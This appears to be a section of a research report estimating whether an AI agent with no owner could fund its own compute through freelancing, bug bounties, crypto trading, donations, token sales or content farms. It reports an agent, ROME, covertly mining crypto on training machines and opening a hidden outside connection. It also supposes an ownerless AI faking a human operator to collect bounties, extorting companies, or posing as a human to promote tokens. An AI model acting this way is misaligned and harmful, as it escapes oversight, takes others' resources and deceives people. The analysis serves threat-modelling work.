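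An agent can reliably write product descriptions and routine reports, but so can the client's own chatbot, which pushes down the price. Later sections consider by how much. The articles that still earn a good fee are the ones the agent is most likely to get wrong. GDPval and Epoch's tests measure the quality of the writing, but neither measures whether a client would pay for it.

### How much work would each budget need?

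The small agent needs only $10 a day, so one accepted $200 job, after a 10 percent commission, would support it for 18 days. Two such jobs a month would leave some money to cover failed attempts, if the agent used a cheap model and chose jobs that the model could do. An agent working as a programmer or writer could manage this with a couple of tolerant clients, so freelancing could plausibly support an agent this small.

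An agent with its own weights on a rented server needs $1,037 a day. To earn that before commission, it would need 1.7 accepted projects a day at the mean price of $600, or 5.2 at the median of $200. The experienced freelancers whom Mazeika and colleagues recruited had earned $23,364 each in total on Upwork, which would pay for the server for less than 23 days.

Such an agent would also have a weaker model, since closed models hold all the top scores on the Remote Labor Index. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model performs about as well as the best closed models of six or seven months earlier, according to Mantell and Stewart. If the same gap applied to freelancing, an open-weight agent in November 2026 would succeed on between 4 and 16 percent of projects. To reach 1.7 acceptances a day, it would have to attempt between 11 and 41 projects daily. The agent might have enough computing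 power, since one server can run many attempts at once. But it would also need new clients every day to replace those whose projects it had failed to complete acceptably.

A thousand copies, each with its own server, would need about 1,730 accepted projects a day at $600 each, or about 630,000 a year. At $200 each, they would need three times as many. They would also be bidding against one another and against every freelancer who uses the same models.

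## Could it live on bug bounties?

A company's bug bounty is open to anyone who finds a flaw, so a newcomer avoids the hardest part of freelancing, which is persuading a client to hire them. One AI agent earned at least $53,000 in bounties in about five months of 2026, enough to run a $10-a-day agent for more than 14 years. But two experienced hackers were behind it, and HackerOne, the largest bounty platform, forbids AI agents from working without a human.

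### From report to payment

A program publishes its scope, meaning the websites, apps or code that people may test and the methods they may use. Someone who finds a flaw within that scope writes a report. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual contents as a title, details of the flaw and steps for reproducing it.

The company's security staff then triage the report by checking whether the flaw is real, in scope and not already reported. A duplicate report normally earns nothing, even if the hunter found the flaw independently. If the report is valid and new, staff rate the flaw's severity, which largely determines the payment. HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025) gives the median bounties at software companies as $150 for a low-severity flaw, $500 for medium, $1,500 for high and $3,000 for critical.

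Bounties can take a long time to arrive. Zhang and colleagues note that triage may involve several messages over weeks or months, and HackerOne (2026) reports that resolving a report takes 62 days on average. If a program paid only after resolving the report, the $10-a-day agent would need $620 to cover its costs until then. An agent running its own weights on a rented server would need more than $64,000.

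### Easy to check, hard to live on

Like programming, bounty work suits an AI because the agent can often test its results, here by checking that a flaw is real before reporting it. The work also requires little contact with the company beyond the report. But the agent must still judge whether the behavior it found is a flaw or intended. The software company Elastic explains in *Agents vs. agents* that many of the reports it receives describe features that work as intended.

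Income is very uneven. In the year to June 2025, the median researcher on HackerOne earned $13,800, the average was $39,500 and the top earner made $1.08 million. A few large awards account for much of the gap. The average critical bounty at software companies was $14,069, nearly five times the median critical bounty. Most of the money also comes from a small number of programs. The top 100 of HackerOne's more than 1,950 programs paid $51.4 million of the $81 million total.

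Even successful hunters can start slowly. HackerOne's *Why the Best Researchers Are Thriving in the Age of AI* profiles one of the 77 people who have earned over $1 million on the platform. That hunter made $8,000 working part-time in the first year and $100,000 in the second.

The median researcher's $13,800 would run the small agent for almost four years but would pay for the rented server for only 13 days.

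### BountyBench

Zhang and colleagues, at Stanford and Berkeley, built BountyBench to measure agents' work in bounty money. They set up working copies of 25 open-source systems and chose 40 flaws in them for which real programs had paid between $10 and $30,485. Each flaw gives rise to three tasks:

- **Detect:** the agent receives the software and has to find a flaw that nobody has described to it.
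- **Exploit:** the agent receives a description of the flaw and has to demonstrate that it works.
- **Patch:** the agent receives the description and has to repair the code without breaking anything else.

The researchers scored a Detect answer by running the agent's demonstration on the original software and on a repaired version. If it worked only on the original, the agent had found the flaw. Each agent had up to three attempts at each task.

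The table shows five of the eight agents. OpenAI makes the coding tool Codex CLI, Anthropic makes the coding tool Claude Code, and the researchers built the custom agents.

| Agent | Flaws found | Bounties for finding | Token cost | Flaws fixed | Bounties for fixing | Token cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI, o3-high | 12.5% | $3,720 | $123 | 90% | $14,152 | $45 |
| Codex CLI, o4-mini | 5% | $2,400 | $70 | 90% | $14,422 | $21 |
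| Claude Code | 5% | $1,350 | $185 | 87.5% | $13,862 | $82 |
| Custom agent, DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% | $125 | $115 | 50% | $4,318 | $45 |
| Custom agent, o3-high | 0% | $0 | $368 | 35% | $3,216 | $298 |

The costs appear to be totals for all 40 tasks of each kind, since the custom agents' token limits were too low for them to spend that much on one task. If so, the best agent spent $123 to find five flaws worth $3,720, a return of about 30 to 1. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, found one flaw and barely covered its costs.

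The models were probably not just remembering published reports. Together, the eight agents found $9,700 worth of flaws, and $7,920 of that came from flaws made public after the models' training data ended. When the researchers told the agents the general type of weakness to look for, the total rose to $18,705. There are fewer than 1,000 such types, so an agent could in principle try each one, though this would cost much more.

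An agent with the same skills would do worse on real bounty programs than on BountyBench, where every system contained at least one flaw that had earned a bounty and no rival could report it first. On a real program, the agent may spend days searching software in which other people have already found every flaw it can find.

### AI hunters on real programs

Two bug hunters, Thacker and JD (2026), describe their $53,000 agent in *we built a hackbot*. They count 126 reports in the first half of 2026. Programs had accepted or were still reviewing 77, had closed 35 as duplicates and had rejected 14. The largest award was $15,000, and the 11 others the post lists ranged from $240 to $7,500 and totaled $38,326.

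Thacker and JD do not publish their total spending, but they write that a skilled hacker can now spend hundreds of dollars on tokens to find bugs worth thousands in bounties. At one point, they were wasting 80 percent of their tokens on attempts to log in to websites that block automated visitors.

The agent was far less reliable than its low rejection rate suggests. At first, about 80 percent of its findings were false. Thacker and JD added a second agent whose only job was to disprove them, and the share fell to about 60 percent. Programs rejected only 11 percent of the reports, so the two hackers presumably removed most of the remaining false findings themselves. They had also spent a year writing the agent's instructions. An AI with no owner would have to write its own instructions and check its own findings.

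However, the AI might not need a closed model. Open-weight models lag closed ones by six or seven months in cybersecurity, so the open-weight models of late 2026 should be about as capable as the closed models available when Thacker and JD were running their agent.

An earlier and more famous case is XBOW, a company that makes an automated security tester. XBOW announced in *The Road to Top 1* that its system had reached first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard. The newsletter The Donut (2025) repeats the company's figures of about 1,060 submissions in 90 days, including 54 critical and 242 high-severity ones. NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, about the professor who leads XBOW, reports only 285 vulnerabilities.

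None of these figures is an income. Prins, a co-founder of HackerOne, writes in *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity* that the leaderboard measures reputation. XBOW also soon moved away from bounties. In August 2025, after its system had reached first place worldwide, Waisman (2025) wrote in *XBOW on HackerOne* that the company would now focus on testing customers' software before release. Contracts with customers probably provide steadier income than bounties.

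XBOW and the hackbot are also exceptional. HackerOne's 2025 report found that 49 percent of hackbots' reports were valid. It counted just over 560 valid reports from autonomous agents, less than 1 percent of the year's 84,900.

### A worked example

A hunter's monthly profit, before any platform penalties, is roughly

**N × (v × (1 − d) × B − c)**

where N is the number of reports, v is the share that describe real flaws, d is the share of those that are duplicates, B is the typical award, and c is the cost of searching per report, including searches that find nothing.

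Suppose an agent sends 10 reports a month and spends $30 on each, for a total of $300, the whole monthly budget of the $10-a-day agent. That is at the low end of what top hunters spend on tokens, which is hundreds to thousands of dollars a month according to the security newsletter tl;dr sec. Thacker and JD's results give v = 89 percent and d = 31 percent. Without people to filter the findings, v would be about 40 percent. The 80 percent duplicate rate in the last two rows is a made-up figure for a crowded program.

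| Case | Real | Duplicates among real | Award | Monthly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People filter the findings | 89% | 31% | $500 | about $2,760 |
| The agent sends everything its checker passes | 40% | 31% | $500 | $1,075 |
| The same agent on a crowded program | 40% | 80% | $500 | $100 |
| Crowded program, low-severity flaws | 40% | 80% | $150 | −$180 |

Duplicate reports matter a great deal here, and they are likely to increase. In McKinsey's *HackerOne CEO Kara Sprague on how AI is reshaping cybersecurity*, Sprague says that nearly 90 percent of HackerOne's researchers use leading AI models. People who use similar models to examine the same software will often find the same flaws.

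As with freelancing, the agent would need savings to cover months without income, even in the second case, where it expects fewer than three paid reports a month.

An agent that relied on $500 awards to pay for its own rented server would have to send about 100 reports a month, even with the filtered success rate. That is four times as many as Thacker and JD sent. Bounties could not support a thousand copies. All HackerOne programs paid out $89.1 million between July 2025 and June 2026, which would support about 235 servers if the copies won every bounty.

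### How programs responded to AI reports

The agent in the second row profits by sending six false reports for every four real ones. Since 2025, bounty programs have changed their rules to stop this.

The best-known case is curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that payments would stop on January 31. The program had confirmed 87 flaws and paid over $100,000, according to *7 CVEs, $96, and the Market That Stopped Paying* (2026) by Alex, a land surveyor who hunts for bugs with AI. AI-written reports had reduced the share of valid submissions from more than one in six to less than one in 20.

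According to LWN, Stenberg had tried milder measures first. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough.

By the time the bounty closed, AI was also finding real flaws in curl. In May 2025, Stenberg wrote in a post quoted by Willison (2025) that he had not seen a single valid report made with AI's help. When the program ended, he knew of more than a hundred good ones, according to Tsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. These were not enough to save the program, because maintainers still had to read all the bad reports.

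Google followed in October 2026, when it stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source bounty program because of a rise in automated submissions, most of them invalid (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). It promised an update in early 2027. Keverenge (2026) writes in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* that Google had already demanded stronger proof and dropped some smaller rewards in March. Some AI reports had described real coding mistakes in parts of a program that could never run.

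Other programs stayed open but made it harder for newcomers to take part. Node.js, a system for running JavaScript code, now requires a minimum score on Signal, HackerOne's measure of how good a hunter's earlier reports were. According to *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026), new researchers with no score have been unable to submit reports to Node.js through HackerOne since February 19. An agent that lost its account and opened another would have no score either, so it could not submit reports there.

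In May 2026, HackerOne introduced penalties for AI misuse, including inventing findings and submitting poor reports in bulk. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) lists a final warning for the first offense, a 12-month suspension for the second and a permanent ban for the third. Our unfiltered agent could be permanently banned within its first month.

pwnkit, which makes an AI tool for security testing, also examined the policies of 590 HackerOne programs. Only 231 were both open and paying, and 172 of those did not ban automated tools. Just two of the 590 explicitly allowed them. pwnkit sorted the policies by searching for keywords, so the counts are approximate, but an agent that follows the rules clearly has far fewer places to work than the size of the platform suggests.

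An AI with no owner cannot follow the rules. HackerOne's *Code of Conduct* says that hackbots "must not operate in a fully autonomous manner". A human expert has to confirm each finding before submission, and the human operator collects the bounty and answers for the hackbot's conduct. An ownerless AI would have to pretend that such a person existed, so even a perfect report would earn it gray-market income. It would also have to complete identity and tax forms before being paid, which a later section covers.

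Some programs are adapting to AI instead of shutting it out. Wordfence, which pays for reports of flaws in WordPress software, says in *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) that the share of reports made with AI rose from 16 percent in late 2025 to about 66 percent in spring 2026. Elastic received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in the previous two years combined. It built an AI system that triages each report for about $2 and rejects roughly 70 percent at the first stage. A person makes the final decision. Cheap filtering could keep programs open to hunters who submit good reports, including AI hunters.

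Programs also risk losing valid reports if they cut their rewards too far. HackerOne studied 68 cases in which a program lowered bounties by at least 20 percent, and valid reports fell by an average of 22 percent over the next 12 weeks. An AI with low running costs might keep working after human hunters left. But Prins advises companies to make sure their bounties reflect what matters most to them as hackbots get better at finding low- and medium-severity flaws, the kind for which a small agent would be most likely to win bounties.

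### Getting paid for the repair

Some programs also pay for fixing flaws. While its open-source bounty is partly closed, Google is directing people to its Patch Rewards Program, which pays for security improvements to its open-source projects. Agents seem better suited to fixing flaws than to finding them. In BountyBench, the best agents repaired 90 percent of the flaws but found only 12.5 percent.

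However, those agents started with a full description of each flaw. An agent that wants to be paid for repairs has to find a problem that is still open and get the project's maintainers to accept its fix. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a patch could pass their tests and still break something else or leave part of the flaw in place. Maintainers have to check for this, so a flood of AI-written patches could cause the same trouble as a flood of reports.

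### When a request for money becomes extortion

A bounty is honest income when the company has invited the search, the hunter has stayed within the rules and the company pays what it offered. An agent could also find a flaw at a company with no bounty program. If it reports the flaw in full and mentions that it would welcome a payment, the company can say no and still fix the problem. (Testing someone's systems without permission may be illegal in itself.)

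The request becomes extortion when the agent uses the flaw as leverage. HackerOne bans people who demand a reward in exchange for information about a flaw, threaten to publish an unfixed flaw unless they get a bounty, or hint that they are withholding other flaws until they are paid. Income from extortion is criminal, and we do not count it as gray-market. Extortion also falls outside our definition of fraud, because the victim pays under pressure and may not have been deceived.

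Program closures make extortion more tempting. The education nonprofit Code.org has paused its paid bounty program but still asks people to report flaws by email, and its *CodeAI Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* forbids extortion. An agent that had spent its savings on finding a serious flaw there would have no bounty to pay its server bill with.

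## Could it live on crypto trading and arbitrage?

An AI with no owner would have to answer fewer questions about itself in crypto trading than in any other way of earning money. It needs no clients, and some exchanges let anyone with a wallet trade, so it doesn't have to lie about what it is. But it needs money to start with. At a return of 10 percent a year, the $10-a-day agent would need $36,500. In most tests with real money, AI traders have lost part of what they started with.

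### Trading without an account

A crypto wallet doesn't require a name, which *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists among the main features of cryptocurrencies. Some exchanges don't require one either. A centralized exchange is a company that keeps accounts for its customers, while a decentralized exchange is a program that runs on a blockchain, the shared record of who owns which coins. The program typically manages a pool of two cryptocurrencies, and anyone can swap one for the other at a price it calculates. A decentralized exchange has no account holders and no rule against AI traders. An agent that makes a profit there has earned honest income, because the other side gets the coins it agreed to and the agent has deceived nobody.

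AI agents already trade crypto. Wu (2026), in *Where AI meets blockchain*, writes that a typical autonomous agent controls its own wallet and can swap or lend tokens, although most agents have preset spending limits. Wu also warns that people can trick an agent into a bad transaction or steal its key, and that nobody can reverse a blockchain payment. An AI with no owner also has to buy computing power with its profits, which a later section covers.

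### How much money it needs first

If the agent lives on its trading profits and leaves the rest of its money invested, the amount it needs is

**starting capital = yearly running costs ÷ yearly return after trading costs**

For the small agent, that is $3,650 ÷ 0.10 = $36,500.

| Budget | Cost per year | Capital needed at 10% | Capital needed at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small agent | $3,650 | $36,500 | $7,300 |
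| Own weights | about $378,000 | $3.8 million | $757,000 |
| A thousand copies | about $378 million | $3.8 billion | $757 million |

An agent with only $1,000 would need a return of 365 percent a year to pay for itself. Unless it can trade far better than most investors, a trading agent must start with ten years of running costs in capital, while a freelancing agent can start with enough money for a few attempts.

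The agent also needs fairly steady profits. If the $36,500 account loses 20 percent in its first year and the agent withdraws its usual $3,650, $25,550 is left. From then on, the agent needs a return of 14.3 percent a year just to cover its costs.

The cost of running the model can use up much of the profit. For *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), Barton, Constantakis and colleagues gave several models the same 416 recorded trading situations. Claude Fable 5 cost $203.61, or about 49 cents per decision, while qwen3.7-plus cost $8.25, or about 2 cents. An agent that made a decision every 15 minutes would spend $1.90 a day on qwen3.7-plus and $47 a day on Fable 5, which is almost half of a $36,500 account over a year. The researchers could not measure any difference in decision quality, so the cheaper model is the obvious choice. A decision costs the same whether the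 account holds $1,000 or $1 million, which puts small traders at a disadvantage.

### Betting on prices

The simplest way to trade is to bet that a price will rise or fall. In crypto, traders often do this with perpetual futures, contracts that follow a coin's price and never expire. These contracts allow leverage, which lets traders take a position larger than their stake. At 20 times leverage, $1,000 controls a $20,000 position, and a 5 percent move against the trader wipes out the $1,000.

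The best-known test is Alpha Arena, a contest in which the research lab Nof1 gave six leading models $10,000 each in October 2025 to trade crypto perpetuals for 17 days. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) explains that all six received the same instructions and market data but no news, and could use up to 20 times leverage. Qwen3-Max gained 22.3 percent and DeepSeek V3.1 4.9 percent.

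The other four models lost heavily, though reports differ on how much. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* gives GPT-5's loss as 63 percent, while the balances in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* imply 59 percent. The six accounts together lost between 28 and 30 percent, whether calculated from Sina's figures or ForkLog's. Qwen's profit would pay to run the small agent for more than seven months, and the money GPT-5 lost would have paid for about 20. No account in the contest simply held bitcoin, so the results don't show how much of each gain or loss came from the market.

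In the next round, eight models traded tokens linked to US technology stocks under four sets of rules. The 32 accounts together lost about a third of their $320,000, and only six made money. Grok 4.20 came first, gaining 12.1 percent across its four accounts. Qwen, which had won the first round with only 43 trades, made 1,418 trades in a single account. Sina also reports that Flat Circle, which tracks 11 such contests, found a positive median return in only two.

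Barton and colleagues studied a much larger sample of 3,505 agents, all using the same Qwen model. In February and March 2026, the agents traded their users' ether, a major cryptocurrency, for 12 meme coins. After 21 days, 16.2 percent had made a profit, and the median agent had about half of its stake left. Users as a group withdrew 92 percent of the ether they had put in. Part of the loss came from fees, which were 2.3 percent per swap, or about 4.6 percent to buy a coin and sell it again.

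The same team's second group of agents would have lost money even without fees. These agents traded perpetual futures from June 2026, mostly with simulated money at real prices. By late July they had lost $217,000, including $148,000 before fees. In one week in August, 15 percent of the active agents made money, compared with 53 percent of a sample of small traders on the same exchange.

The agents made basic mistakes. They typically used about five times leverage whether a coin's price was stable or volatile. Of the positions where the price moved at least 3 percent in the agent's favor within a day, almost half still closed at a loss. Barton and colleagues calculated that a simple automatic rule for closing positions would have improved the average result by 0.39 percent per position, but none of the 16 rules they tried would have made the group profitable.

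Some tests have gone better, mostly in stocks. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) had 21 models manage simulated portfolios of US stocks and cash at live prices for 50 trading days. All 21 gained between 1.8 and 6.3 percent. In *StockBench* (2025), most models beat the 0.4 percent return from buying and holding the same stocks for four months, and several made more than 2 percent. But a 2 percent gain on $36,500 is $730, which is less than the roughly $1,217 it costs to run the small agent for four months.

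*When Agents Trade* (2025) also reports that agents often beat buying and holding, in both crypto and stocks. But the results depended heavily on which model an agent used. One agent made 21.9 percent on Tesla stock with one model and lost 38.7 percent with another.

*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent success, in which a simulated account gained 34.5 percent between March and August 2026 while a fund tracking the S&P 500 gained 14.4 percent. The system included language models that analyzed news, but the account ran on fixed fallback rules, so the language models did not produce the gain. An AI could write and run such rules, as could anyone else.

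### Prediction markets

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 60 cents therefore implies a probability of about 60 percent. A language model can read the news on thousands of events, but to make money, it has to judge their probabilities better than the other traders do.

In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each in real money to trade on Kalshi, a US exchange. After 57 days, all six had lost between 16.0 and 30.8 percent, and models that did more research did not do better. For the last four weeks, the same models also traded on Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain, where they could choose from all available markets instead of a fixed list. They lost only 1.1 percent on average there, and the best performer was a model that never traded.

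Yu and colleagues' 21 models also traded on Polymarket with simulated money. Four made a profit and 17 lost money, with results ranging from a 20.5 percent gain to a 57.6 percent loss. A model's success in stocks was almost useless for predicting how it would do on Polymarket.

| Test | What the models traded | Money | Length | Accounts in profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, first round | Crypto perpetuals | Real | 17 days | 2 of 6 |
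| Alpha Arena, next round | Stock-linked tokens | Real | About two weeks | 6 of 32 |
| Barton and colleagues, first group | Meme coins | Real | 21 days | 16.2% of 3,505 |
| Prediction Arena | Kalshi contracts | Real | 57 days | 0 of 6 |
| Prediction Arena | Polymarket contracts | Real | Four weeks | 0 of 6 |
| LiveTradeBench | US stocks | Simulated | 50 trading days | 21 of 21 |
| LiveTradeBench | Polymarket contracts | Simulated | 50 trading days | 4 of 21 |

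Most people lose money on prediction markets as well. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues studied 588 million trades on Polymarket and found that the top 1 percent of profitable users took 76.5 percent of the profits. BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds* reports that 68.8 percent of users had lost money since 2022. The successful traders mostly posted offers at their chosen price and waited for someone to accept, while the losers tended to take whatever price was immediately available.

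Automated trading alone gives an AI no advantage, because the busiest traders already use it. According to BeInCrypto, about 5 percent of Polymarket wallets behave like bots, and they produce 75 percent of the trading volume. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that on Kalshi's election markets, only users with more than 5,000 trades made a profit as a group. These users, 0.2 percent of the total, earned 1.5 cents per dollar traded. At that rate, the small agent would have to trade about $243,000 a year to cover its costs, and an agent with its own server would have to trade about $25 million.

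### Skill or luck?

Most of these tests lasted less than three months, which is too short to identify a good trader. Investors often measure performance with the Sharpe ratio, S, which is the average yearly return above the interest on cash, divided by how much the return varies. As a rough rule, we can be confident that a trader's success is not just luck when

**S × √T > 2**

where T is the number of years of trading. A trader with a ratio of 1, which is good, would need four years to pass this test. Over the 17 days of Alpha Arena's first round, a model would have needed a ratio above 9.

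Small accidents can decide a short contest. In one comparison, Barton and colleagues ran two identical agents on schedules 15 minutes apart, and one lost $88 while the other made $21. *Fin-Analyst at FinMMEval 2026 Task 3* (2026) describes a live contest of less than two months in which the ranking reversed between the interim and final results.

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tried to separate skill from luck by repeating the test many times. Six models traded 56 large US stocks with simulated money in three past periods: the crash and recovery of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rising market of 2026. The agents saw each headline only after its publication time. This matters because a simple rule for trading on headlines appeared to earn 0.32 percent per trade when the test matched news to prices by date alone, but lost money when it used exact times.

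Two runs of the same model on the same market ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. Wang then split each return into the part from holding certain kinds of stock and the part from choosing well, which investors call alpha. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. The agents' choices did about as well as random stocks from the same industry, and a simple trend-following rule made more money than any of them.

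These were small and mid-sized models, and a stronger one might do better. But Barton and colleagues included Claude Fable 5 in their comparison and still found no measurable advantage.

An agent that only matches the market is living off its capital, and anyone with the same money could get the same return without AI. A fund tracking the S&P 500 returned 12.1 percent in Wang's 2026 period, so $36,500 in that fund would have made $4,417, enough to run the small agent for a year. In 2022, the same investment would have lost $6,789.

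### Arbitrage

Arbitrage means buying something at one price and selling it at a higher price elsewhere, at almost the same time. The trader only needs to notice the price difference before others do, and doesn't have to predict anything.

*Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (2026) describes a simple form of arbitrage on prediction markets. One "yes" contract and one "no" contract on the same event together always pay $1. If "yes" costs 48 cents and "no" costs 49, a trader can buy both for 97 cents and make 3 cents whatever happens. Ignoring fees, the small agent would need 334 such pairs a day, which cost $324. Kalshi pays out matched pairs immediately, so the agent could use the same $324 again the next day. An agent could therefore support itself through arbitrage with far less capital than it would need for betting on prices.

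Other traders are competing for the same 3 cents. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) estimates that traders made about $39.6 million from arbitrage on Polymarket in the data it examined. If AIs had made all of that money, it would have paid for about 105 of their servers for a year.

Traders can make more money from price differences between centralized and decentralized exchanges. Prices on a centralized exchange change almost instantly, but the Ethereum blockchain adds a new block of transactions only every 12 seconds, so prices on its decentralized exchanges lag. If a coin costs $100 in a decentralized exchange's pool and $100.50 on a centralized exchange, a trader can buy it from the pool and sell it for 50 cents more. The people who supplied the pool's coins bear the loss.

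Only the first trader to reach the pool gets the old price, so traders pay to go first. Specialized companies called block builders decide the order of transactions in most blocks, and traders offer them a share of the expected profit. (Some traders also use paid ordering against ordinary users, by buying just before someone's large purchase and selling just after it. The user gets the coins but pays a worse price. Nobody has lied to the user, so this isn't fraud by our two tests, but the user gains nothing from the trader's involvement.)

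Wu, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability*, estimate that 19 major traders made $233.8 million this way from 7.2 million trades over 19 months, or about $32 per trade before paying the builders. Three of them made about three-quarters of the total. Only 11 of the 23 major traders they identified were still active in early 2025, when the top three accounted for 90 percent of the volume.

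A newcomer would need very fast connections and enough capital to trade and to survive a sudden price change between buying and selling. Some of the leading traders also have close ties to particular block builders. An independent agent would have to outbid these traders, who pass most of their earnings on to the builder and in some cases appear to lose money on the trades themselves.

A language model is also too slow to make each decision itself, since a profitable price difference may last only seconds. An agent could write a fast trading program instead, but it would compete with programs from specialist firms such as Wintermute, which stayed among the leaders for the whole 19 months. The agent would also need an account with a centralized exchange, so this kind of arbitrage lacks crypto's main advantage for an AI with no owner.

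Even if a group of AIs took all the profit and paid the builders nothing, $233.8 million over 19 months would support only about 390 rented servers.

### Selling tokens and asking for donations

An agent with a following might receive donations and not need to trade well. Truth Terminal, the chatbot with its own wallet that Qu and colleagues mention, received $50,000 in bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen in 2024. That is more than the $36,500 the small agent would need to invest to live on the returns, although it would pay for a rented server for only 48 days. A donation like this is honest income if the donor knows that the recipient is an AI and what it will do with the money, but it would be fraud if the AI pretended to be a person in need.

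Donations depend on attention, which is hard to attract repeatedly. People may give money to the first chatbot that asks for its independence, but they would probably stop giving once many chatbots had asked.

An agent can also create a token and sell it. Virtuals, a platform for launching AI agents, has a token whose total market value Wu puts at $500 million to $800 million. The total for the token of Olas, a similar project, is about $10 million. These figures are the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens, so they don't measure income. A creator who tried to sell a large holding would push the price down.

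A meme coin produces no income, so its creator's profit comes from the buyers, many of whom lose money. In Barton and colleagues' first group, 1,544 agents bought the same coin within one hour. Of the 82 launch-day buyers who still held their coins when the researchers checked, 89 percent had a loss.

Whether selling a coin is honest depends on what the buyers believe. If the agent says that it is an AI, that it created the coin and that the coin is only a joke, buyers get what they agreed to. If it poses as a human to promote a coin with a real use, the income is gray-market. Promising a product that will never exist is fraud. A later section covers how much crypto scams bring in.

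### Mining on someone else's machines

In March 2026, Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* described an agent that tried to get cryptocurrency without customers or trades. Researchers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba were training an agent called ROME when security alarms went off. Without being asked, the agent had tried to mine cryptocurrency on the training machines and had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer. The researchers then tightened its restrictions and changed its training.

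Mining means performing calculations that help secure a blockchain, in return for new coins. It is legitimate when miners use their own machines or pay for the ones they use. ROME would have made the owners of the training machines pay for the computing and electricity without their consent. The coins would have been the proceeds of taking those resources, even though the calculations would have been valid.

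To profit from mining, an AI that rented its machines would have to earn more in coins than it spent on rent. Wu notes that Bitcoin mining requires specialized chips that cannot run AI, and that miners' profit margins have shrunk since April 2024, when the number of new coins per block halved. Many mining companies now lease their sites to AI companies instead, because AI brings in much more money for the same electricity.

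## Could it live on mass-produced content?

An AI can write a thousand articles for a few dollars, but it earns money only if people read them. A content farm publishes articles, videos, songs or books in bulk to earn a little from each. If website advertising brings in $2 per thousand views, the $10-a-day agent needs 5,000 views a day, and an agent that rents its own server needs more than 500,000. At least one business built on AI-made videos earns enough to rent that server. On one music service, however, up to 85 percent of plays of AI songs were fake.

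### How content earns money

An advertising network places ads on a website and gives the owner part of what the advertisers spend. Video platforms also share their advertising income with uploaders. Streaming services pay royalties that depend on how often people play a song. Self-published authors receive part of the price of each copy sold. The owner of an affiliate link earns a commission when a reader follows it to a shop and buys something.

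Advertising rates vary widely with the subject and the audience's country, so the table assumes round numbers for ads. The music rate comes from a fraud case described below. AI Musicpreneur, a website about making music with AI, estimates that 1,040 automated accounts, each playing about 636 songs a day, brought in $1.2 million a year. At about 241 million plays a year, that is about $5 per thousand plays.

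| Source | Income | Needed for $10 a day | Needed for $1,037 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website ads | $2 per thousand views (assumed) | 5,000 views | about 518,000 views |
| Video ads | $2 per thousand views (assumed) | 5,000 views | about 518,000 views |
| Music streaming | $5 per thousand plays | 2,000 plays | about 207,000 plays |
| Ebooks | $2 per sale | 5 sales | about 520 sales |
| Affiliate links | $2 per sale (assumed) | 5 sales | about 520 sales |

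Amazon pays authors 70 percent of the price of a $2.99 ebook, which is about $2. A 4 percent commission on a $50 purchase is also $2. If one visitor in 500 bought something, either would bring in about $4 per thousand visits.

Newcomers usually have to wait for their first payment. AdSense, Google's advertising program for websites, pays about three weeks after the end of the month, and only once an account has earned $100. An agent that started on the first of the month would therefore need savings of about $500, even if its site attracted enough readers from the first day. Amazon pays for ebooks about two months after the end of the month in which they sell. It also closes new affiliate accounts that do not produce three sales within 180 days.

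Video and music platforms also require a minimum audience before they pay. To share in advertising income in 2025, a YouTube channel needed 1,000 subscribers and either 4,000 hours of viewing in a year or 10 million views of short videos in 90 days. Since 2024, Spotify has paid nothing for a track with fewer than 1,000 plays in the previous 12 months. An agent with a thousand songs played 900 times each would earn nothing from Spotify, although the same 900,000 plays of one song would be worth about $4,500 at the rate in the table.

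### Ten cents a post

The blogging agent that Qu and colleagues describe reportedly earned $200 in one week, or roughly ten cents for each of its 2,000 posts. This is believable, since at $2 per thousand views each post would need only 50 views. But their only source is a 2025 LinkedIn post by the agent's developer, Luis Benavides, and they cite no payment records or independent check. They say the money came through a platform but don't name it, and they don't give the agent's costs or its income in any other week.

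With so little income per post, the choice of model determines whether the agent makes a profit. Suppose the agent reads 10,000 tokens of source material for each post and writes 1,500, or about 1,100 words. At the prices in the first section, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would cost about half a cent per post, or about $10 for 2,000 posts. Claude Fable 5.2 would cost 14 cents per post, and the agent would lose $80 on the same 2,000 posts.

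How long the posts keep earning also matters. If they kept bringing in $200 a week, the small agent could stop writing. If the income halved each week, they would earn $400 in total, enough to run the agent for 40 days. If each post earned ten cents once and then nothing, an agent with its own server would have to publish about 10,400 posts a day to cover its costs, and a thousand copies would need more than 10 million.

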